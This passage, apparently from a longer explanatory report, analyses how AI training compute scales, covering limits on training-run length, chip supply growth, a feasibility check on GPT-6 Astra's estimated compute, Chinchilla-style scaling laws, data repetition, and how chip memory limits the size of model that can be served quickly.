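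A company's total spending is also a bad guide to the size of its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This spending also pays for experiments, so it could rise even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

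Longer training runs have supplied a third of the growth, and run length is the input with the clearest limit. A three-month run made a thousand times longer would take 250 years. The practical limit is much lower, because chips and methods improve during a run. A developer that starts earlier has more time to train but commits to older hardware and methods.

Suppose a company wants a finished model on a certain date and has a fixed budget for hardware. If it trains for t years, it has to start t years before that date. Let g be the combined growth rate of training methods and of FLOP per dollar. The effective compute of the finished run is then proportional to

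t × e^(−g × t)

The first factor is the benefit of training for longer, and the second is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. Their product is largest when the training length, t, equals 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic progress and FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that these grow by 3x and 1.35x a year, so g is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.40. The best training length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

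For example, suppose one training run lasts 18 months and another starts nine months later but finishes on the same day. The later run has half the time, but nine months of progress at these rates make each dollar of computing about 2.9 times as effective, so it ends up with about 1.4 times the effective compute of the longer run.

The limit is this short mainly because methods keep improving. With hardware progress alone, the best length would be about 40 months, and no developer has come near that. The nine-month figure therefore depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts at 2x to 6x a year. Allowing for that uncertainty, Epoch puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months. The calculation also assumes that a run keeps the hardware and methods it began with. An earlier version included rising budgets, which are a reason to wait because the company can afford more chips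 later. Epoch now gives this less weight because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips partway through a run.

Training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 for language models that ranked in the top five by compute at release. If that trend continues, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Once training time stops growing, training compute would grow only about 2.4x a year if the number of chips and the speed of each chip kept increasing at their past rates. A thousandfold increase would then take eight years instead of five. To keep compute growing at the earlier rate of 4.2x a year, developers would have to increase the number of chips in their largest runs about threefold every year, compared with 1.7x in the past. They could do this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over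 several sites.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Whether developers can get that many chips depends partly on how many the industry makes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about 6x a year. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may just reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

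These figures are for new chips. According to Epoch AI, the total stock, including chips sold in earlier years, grew about 3.3x a year from 2022, and 2.6x in the latest year with a published figure.

Supply, like training compute, grows through both more chips and faster ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were around 1.2 times as fast on average. So the 2.5x a year should be compared with the 2.4x that chip numbers and speed have together contributed to the largest training runs, and the two are close. If supply keeps growing at this pace, the largest runs can grow about as fast without using a larger share of it, but not fast enough to also make up for the end of longer training times.

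The leading developers' compute could grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they took a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These shares are already rising. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, which would outpace the supply even if neither company got more computation per dollar. But going from half of the world's compute to all of it would give the leading developers only a one-time doubling.

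Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Josh You told Transformer that using about half of OpenAI's chips for three months on a single training run would be "pretty irresponsible".

### Checking an estimate for GPT-6 Astra

Axios reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI has not published the training compute, but the New York Times estimated it in October 2026 at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, according to *AI*, an issue of a technology newsletter (Parekh, 2026). The newsletter also gives 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and a 50-million-fold increase since then. Multiplying those two numbers gives 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra.

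The hardware formula can test whether such a run was possible on Astra's 100,000 or so chips. The test needs two assumptions: a speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which is about what Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do with 8-bit numbers, and a utilisation of 40%. The training time is then

9 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days

This is a reasonable length for a large run. If OpenAI trained in 16-bit instead, at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the run would have taken 116 days, or 154 days at 30% utilisation. All three durations are well within Epoch's nine-month limit. You's estimates fit as well. He told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, equivalent to roughly 85,000 B200s if he meant H100s.

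The check shows that the estimate is feasible but can't confirm it. In 100 days at the 8-bit speed, the same cluster would have performed 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly twice as much. The estimate and the check also may not be independent. Parekh writes that the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates, and Epoch often calculates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, as this check does.

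If the figure is about right, Astra used around twice the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in September 2026, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grew 50 million times in the eight years from GPT-1 to Astra, or about ninefold a year, but much of that growth came early. GPT-1 was tiny by the standards of its time, and GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much compute two years later. Epoch AI found that language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds by around 2020, and their growth then slowed. From GPT-3 to Astra, training compute rose about 2,900-fold in a little over six years, or 3.5x a year, which is below the long-term trend. At 4x a year, Astra would have used about twice as much compute as estimated, and at 5x about eight times as much.

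The table splits the increase between GPT-3 and Astra in the same way as Epoch's breakdown, using the assumptions behind the 52-day figure.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10x | 29% |
| Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁵ (assumed) | 40x | 46% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% (assumed) | 2x | 9% |
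| Training time | 14.8 days | 52 days (calculated) | 3.5x | 16% |

Speed per chip accounts for a much larger share here than the 27% Epoch found across 63 models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two exaggerate the gain from faster chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, a design already three years old, and the table assumes that it trained Astra on recent chips in a shorter number format. If Astra were assumed to use 16-bit arithmetic instead, the share for speed per chip would drop to 36% and the share for training time would rise to 26%, with no change in the total.

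## Scaling experiments: what more parameters and more data each buy

A developer with ten times the training compute has to choose how much of it to use for a larger model and how much for more training tokens. Released models are a poor guide to that choice because they also differ in their data, methods and post-training. Researchers therefore train many small models with the same recipe, change only the number of parameters or tokens, and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict the loss of larger models before training them.

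### Larger models first, then a balance

The first widely used scaling laws came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in both parameters and data, which means that multiplying either one by a given factor cut the loss by the same percentage, as long as nothing else limited the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%. The model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference.

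Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models larger, and stop training long before the loss levelled off. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use less than twice as many tokens. Many developers built models this way. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

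DeepMind then tested the advice on a larger scale. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too few tokens. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each.

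Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model does worse if the run ends before the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule however many tokens a model trained on, so their shorter runs did worse than they could have. Their models were also mostly very small, and their parameter counts left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model. In a direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size the older law recommended, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size their own law recommended. The smaller model had the lower loss.

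"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Its main test, much larger than its earlier experiments, was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Using Chinchilla also took about a quarter of the computation per token.

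The comparison was not perfectly controlled, and it covered only one pair of large models. Chinchilla used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. It was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material. Still, the researchers predicted the result before training Chinchilla, and it went against what most developers were doing.

Rebalancing parameters and data brought a worthwhile but limited gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it accounted for a 3.7-fold reduction in compute by 2023. The reduction grows with scale, but they estimate that it is less than tenfold over much of the range now in use.

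### The loss formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25. Gopher's main problem was a shortage of data, so its large size helped little.

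The table starts from Chinchilla and changes one thing at a time.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 |
| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |
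| Chips ten times as fast | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

Faster chips leave the loss unchanged because the formula has no term for speed.

Without more data, the gains from adding parameters soon reach a limit. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of about 1.85, so it would still be worse than the model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

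The improvements look small because most of the loss, 1.69, is error that no model can remove. By this formula, the hundredfold increase in compute that traditionally separates GPT generations lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which is a fall of only 6% but removes about half of the avoidable error.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) later found mistakes in the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The program also gave a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

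The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.93 with ten times the parameters, 1.93 with ten times the tokens and 1.89 with ten times both. Adding data no longer helps more than adding parameters, which makes sense if Chinchilla was already well balanced. The corrected constants also imply that Chinchilla should have had about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the other two methods and the ratio Chinchilla actually used. The original constants implied about 70.

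How extra compute is split between parameters and tokens matters little when the increase is modest. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, an even split gives a loss of 1.92, and putting everything into either parameters or tokens gives 1.93. The gap is wider with a hundred times the compute, where an even split gives 1.89 and parameters alone give 1.91.

### Does the 20-to-1 ratio hold for larger models?

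The New York Times' estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 1,500 times Chinchilla's, so applying the formula to today's largest models is a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that, at higher compute, the best model size grew a little more slowly than their law assumed, which suggests that large models need more tokens per parameter than the law predicts.

Farseer, a newer scaling law, predicts the same quantity. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million H100 hours. They found that the benefit of extra data depends on model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula assumes it is the same for all sizes, so their law lets the exponent on data change with size. They fitted both laws to small runs and used them to predict larger or otherwise untried ones, including a 25-billion-parameter model. Farseer's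 average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

According to Farseer, 20 tokens per parameter is right for runs of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and the best ratio rises steadily for larger runs. Li and colleagues point out that recent Llama and Qwen models use higher ratios, but this is weak support because developers have another reason to use more tokens. The best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

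### Why developers train small models for longer

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the usual term, over-training, for training on more than the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter to reduce inference compute.

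Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, could reach the same loss as Chinchilla by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. This would take 30% more training compute, but every token the model later read or wrote would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have needed less compute in total. But a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss under the same formula, however much data it had.

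Real models go much further than this example. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens, or 889 per parameter. That is about 44 times the Chinchilla ratio. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 889 times the recommended ratio.) Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. The paper also argues that overtraining is more worthwhile when a system makes several attempts at each problem, because each attempt takes less compute with a smaller model.

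A new model can be smaller than the one it replaces because its developer chose to spend more on training it and less on running it.

### Adding parameters without adding compute

With sparse models, researchers can separately test the effects of parameter count and computation per token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple with mixture-of-experts models in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They varied the share of experts left idle for each token from 0% to 98%, at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP.

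At every budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss than the best dense ones. The extra parameters gave the models more room to store what they learned. With fewer active parameters, the models used less compute per token, so they could train on more tokens with the same total compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own runs at five budgets. An increase in total parameters, like the one Musk announced for Grok 5, can therefore improve a model even if training compute stays the same.

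The result depends on having room for the extra parameters. When Abnar and colleagues held the total fixed, sparser models had fewer active parameters, and beyond some point their loss rose. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best at most budgets. The researchers counted only FLOP, leaving out memory use and data movement between chips, both of which may rise with sparsity. Their formula explained 99% of the variation in the data they fitted it to, but only 68% among the sparsest models, which they had kept out of the fit.

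Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on most tasks, but the dense ones were better at reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suggest this may be because a dense model does more computation per token when it answers. If so, letting a sparse model write out its reasoning could make up the difference. In a small test on school mathematics problems, the one sparse model they tried gained more from longer answers than expected for a dense model with a similar number of active parameters.

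### When the data runs out

All of these strategies need more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower reading of Suleyman's forecast for 2028, would need about 140 trillion tokens. One trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 580 trillion. Training on a dataset the size of Qwen3's would mean going through it about four times in the first case and 16 times in the second.

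The formula assumes that every token is new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to measure the value of repeated text. It found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new data. It also found that adding computer code could double the supply of training data, on top of the gain from repetition.

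Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, all new. On the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

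They also found a simple formula for the cost of repetition:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

At 20 training tokens per parameter, four passes over the text add about 0.012 bits per byte to this loss, and 16 passes add about 0.29. If a token is about four bytes long, these increases are roughly 0.03 and 0.8 on the scale of the worked example. Four passes would cancel about a third of the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would get from ten times the parameters and tokens, and 16 passes would add far more loss than that scaling removes. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for models thousands of times larger than those in the experiment. If it does, a developer with a fixed supply of text could repeat it to reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with only a modest penalty, but repeating it enough to reach 10²⁹ would make the model worse.

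In one experiment, more compute produced a worse model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) used 500 million unique tokens and applied the Chinchilla formula as if repeated text were new. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the formula gave 390 million parameters and eight passes over the data, and the model reached a perplexity of 18.95. At twice the compute, it gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the perplexity rose to 20.44. The larger model had started to overfit, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

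Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to the formula. At the higher budget, the best choice under their version was 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes, which lowered the perplexity to 17.73. They also found that much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing too large, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Better methods can thus make up for some of the missing data.

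The two papers disagree about how large a model a fixed supply of text can support. Lovelace and colleagues still saw gains at 2.2 billion parameters with 500 million unique tokens. For the same amount of text, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five passes, and that any extra compute beyond that point makes the model worse. They used different text and a different optimiser, which may explain some of the gap. Both papers agree that larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, with 200 million tokens, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss.

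### How much is a lower loss worth?

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but most people want models for other tasks. In the worked example, increasing both parameters and training tokens tenfold lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. The formula doesn't predict whether the new model will write better software or make fewer mistakes in a legal summary.

Chinchilla's results show that the benefits can be uneven. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test text. Without seeing worked examples first, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher in college mathematics, 32% compared with 37%, and was about as likely to produce toxic text.

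Other studies have found the same unevenness. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the tasks it examined (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale or changed direction. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers have tried more flexible formulas and better scoring, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting such abilities reliably as an open challenge.

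Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. A developer can therefore learn a lot by comparing the losses of its own models, but comparing losses across companies that use different data is much less informative.

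These experiments also cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can improve a model's answers without changing its pretraining loss, so they need separate scaling experiments.

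## How chip memory and speed limit the size of a usable model

A developer can use a scaling law to choose the model size that gives the lowest loss for its training compute. It then has to run the model for customers, few of whom will wait for one that writes only a few words a second. The memory of the chips that run a model mostly determines how large it can be and still answer quickly, and neither formula for training compute includes that memory.

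### Reading the parameters for every token

While a model runs, its parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each AI chip. The processor has very little storage of its own, so it has to read the parameters again for each token it generates.

*Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of study notes, uses the example of Llama 2 7B, whose 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the model takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most 238 tokens a second. Each token also needs about 14 billion FLOP of arithmetic. *Chip Specifications*, a table from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculation takes about 14 microseconds, or about 1/300 of the reading time. A chip with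 ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would therefore generate tokens no faster for this user.

Companies use more of the chip's computing capacity by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to one token from every user. By the figures above, an H100 could serve nearly 300 users before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters. This makes each token much cheaper but doesn't speed up anyone's answer, because the chip must still read all the parameters to produce each user's next token.

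Sparsity also saves less reading from memory when a model serves many users at once. For one user, the system reads only the active parameters for each token. With many users, different tokens go to different experts, so the system reads nearly all of them. If Mixtral's router chose two of its eight experts at random, any given expert would be idle only about 1% of the time with 16 users. If a model used one expert in 30, 100 users would still keep about 97% of the experts busy. In a busy service, the arithmetic per token still depends on the active parameters, but the memory needed and most of the reading time depend on the total parameters.

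The same memory also has to hold a KV cache for each user. This cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. Users can't share a cache, and it grows as the conversation gets longer. A larger model therefore leaves room for fewer or shorter conversations. In *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, kipply (2022) found that a very simple estimate of response time based on these quantities fits measured results.

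For years, memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) took about four. Over a decade, speed would grow 20-fold and memory less than sixfold. The gap did not widen in at least one recent step, from Nvidia's H100 chip to its B200. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Its memory capacity, bandwidth and speed in 16-bit arithmetic are all a little over twice the H100's.

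### The largest model a rack can serve

In 2026 the analyst Vladimir Nesov estimated the largest model that each generation of Nvidia hardware could serve at a useful speed. He based the estimates on memory size, memory bandwidth and a few assumptions about how companies run models, and did not use FLOP/s.

The first input is the time a system needs to read all its memory once. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks, and the chips read all the stacks at the same time, so reading a full rack takes as long as reading one stack. In a GB200 rack, each stack holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1 terabyte a second, so reading it takes about 24 milliseconds. In Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, each stack holds 36 gigabytes but delivers 2.75 terabytes a second, which cuts the time to about 13 milliseconds.

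Nesov then sets a target of 80 tokens a second for each user. That figure counts only the time spent reading memory, and he expects about 60 in practice. He also assumes speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens, the system must complete a pass every 37.5 milliseconds.

A model that is too big for one group of closely linked chips can run on several. An H100 server links eight chips, while a GB200 or Rubin rack links 72. The developer puts the first layers of the model on one system and the next layers on another, and each token goes through them in order. Nesov gives half of the memory to parameters and half to stored context. Let T be the time to read a full stack and N the number of systems in the chain. Each system reads its parameters in turn, which takes N × T/2. Reading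 the context adds only T/2 however long the chain is, because each system reads just the context of the requests it is handling at that moment. So

time per pass = (N + 1) × T/2

This has to be at most 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can be at most 75/T. For GB200 the limit is 75/24, or 3.1, which allows a chain of two racks. For Rubin it is 75/13, or 5.8, which allows four.

The last step is to calculate how many parameters fit in the memory. A parameter stored as a 4-bit number takes half a byte. Since parameters get half the memory, the chain can hold one parameter for every byte of its total memory.

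| System | Memory per system | Time to read it | Longest chain | Ceiling on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

Most of the jump from H100 to GB200 came from linking more chips. A GB200 rack has nine times as many chips as an H100 server, each with 2.4 times the memory. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes longer and its ceiling is lower. Rubin has 50% more memory than the GB200, and its faster reading doubles the length of the chain.

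SemiAnalysis' specifications imply 24 milliseconds for the H100 rather than 20, but the longest chain is still two servers. The speed target has a larger effect on the maximum model size. If users accepted 40 tokens a second, a chain of five GB200 racks could serve a model of about 69 trillion parameters. At 100 tokens a second, the chain could be only one rack long, which would limit the model to 14 trillion. Nesov also points out that serving a model in 8-bit numbers would halve all these maximum sizes.

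### Why GPT-4.5 was probably slow

Nesov estimates that memory limited model size most in 2024. He thinks the largest training runs behind that year's models could have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute-optimal model for such a run, at 8x sparsity, would have had about 4.2 trillion total parameters, over three times as many as H100 or H200 servers could serve at the target speed. Developers could either build a smaller model than their training compute justified or accept a slow and expensive one.

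GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, may be an example of a slow and expensive model. OpenAI has not published its size. Nesov assumes a training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the best model at 8x sparsity has roughly 900 billion active parameters and 7.2 trillion in total. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the parameters take up 3.6 terabytes. GB200 racks were not yet available in large numbers, so the best systems OpenAI might have had were servers with eight B200 chips and about 1.5 terabytes of memory each. The model would have needed a chain of five servers. One pass through the chain would take about 68 milliseconds, mostly to read parameters, so a user could get at most 44 tokens a second even with speculative decoding.

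A single GB200 rack can hold the same model and read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, which allows up to 125 tokens a second. The rack's chips have the same memory bandwidth as those in the servers, so almost all of the gain comes from linking 72 of them closely enough to read the whole model at once instead of one fifth at a time. For a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the wait would fall from nearly four minutes to 80 seconds.

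Nesov calculated this speed from a guessed model size, so it doesn't establish how fast GPT-4.5 was. He says that if the model ran faster than this before the racks arrived, it was probably smaller than he assumes. He also finds it puzzling that OpenAI did not release a version trained to reason once it had the racks to serve one cheaply.

### Projected sizes to 2031

Nesov extended the calculation to future models. The sizes in the table are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on hardware that Nvidia has not yet shipped.

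| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Hardware ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

The compute figures are based on the electrical power that a leading company might devote to one training run, which rises from 300 megawatts for the 2026 model to 3 gigawatts for 2028 and 11 gigawatts for 2031. Nesov assumes three months of training at 40% utilisation. The 2026 row is consistent with the New York Times' estimate of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra and with Musk's statements about models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters.

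In every row the model is smaller than the hardware allows. Nesov expects that in 2028 Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips will be used in a larger rack called Kyber, with 110 terabytes of memory. A chain of four such racks could serve a model with 442 trillion parameters, more than a developer would have the compute to train well. If he is right, the memory shortage that limited models in 2024 has already eased, and training compute is again the main limit on size.

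The growth in total parameters makes these models look more powerful than they are. The 2028 model is 24 times the size of the 2026 one, but a factor of about four comes from moving from 8x to 30x sparsity. A shortage of text also increases the model's size. With unlimited data, the best model for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist. He splits the 4.5-fold shortage evenly between repeating the text and enlarging the model, so the developer goes through the text 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be. The compute used for those extra parameters would be better spent on new text if enough existed.

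Nesov says the jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters makes the gain in training look much larger than it is. Physical compute rises 15-fold, and the extra sparsity is worth perhaps another factor of two. Repeated text offsets some of that gain, so he estimates that effective compute rises about 20-fold. By his rough comparison, the 2028 model would be about as far ahead of the 2026 model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is ahead of its Claude Sonnet 4.5.

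Nesov also estimated the price. Processing a customer's input is mostly arithmetic, so its cost is proportional to the number of active parameters, which grows sixfold from 2026 to 2028. He expects a FLOP on GB200 to cost 1.8 times as much as one on Rubin, so the cost per token would rise only about 3.3-fold. If the 2026 model sells for $10 per million input tokens, as Mythos 5 does, the 2028 model might sell for $33.

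### What readers disputed

The most serious challenge to the ceilings is that a developer can spread the experts of every layer over many servers instead of chaining systems. The servers then read their shares simultaneously, so the reading times no longer add up. DeepSeek designed its V3 model to run this way. Nesov answers that each token must then cross the slower network between servers twice in every layer, and he doubts that the very largest models could do this and stay fast. He also thinks developers would gain little, because adding total parameters helps less once a model is very sparse. But DeepSeek's design shows that the method works at a smaller scale, so the ceilings are better read as soft limits, as Nesov also describes them.

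Another reader objected to the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov uses 120 training tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x, and keeps those ratios fixed as compute grows. The reader preferred the Farseer scaling law, in which the ratio rises with compute, so the largest models would be smaller than Nesov projects. Nesov replied that he took his ratios from experiments, not from the Chinchilla formula, and expects them to stay fairly stable. The reader pointed out that the Chinchilla formula's errors on Farseer's data follow a clear pattern, whereas they would look random if the formula had the right shape. Nobody has published experiments anywhere near 10²⁸ FLOP that could settle this, so the projected sizes for 2028 and 2031 could be well off for this reason alone.

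The same reader had expected higher sparsity in the leading models. Nesov replied that the best sparsity depends on which resource is scarce. A developer with little compute can fill the available memory with extra experts, and he thinks this explains why Chinese models are so sparse. If memory limits the total number of parameters, a less sparse model is better because it uses more of them for each token. The reader found this fairly convincing but noted that outsiders don't know how much training data the leading companies have.

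A reader mentioned reports of a further delay to the Kyber racks, which would leave Nvidia's customers with racks of the present size for longer. By Nesov's method, serving a model with 240 trillion parameters would take a chain of 12 ordinary Rubin racks, and users would get about 36 tokens a second. A developer would probably choose a smaller model instead.

### FLOP/s is a poor guide to how useful a chip is

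Claims that a new chip is many times more powerful usually refer to its FLOP/s. This is a reasonable guide for training, because the text already exists and the system can process thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter from memory. When a model writes an answer, it must produce tokens one at a time, so memory and the links between chips matter much more.

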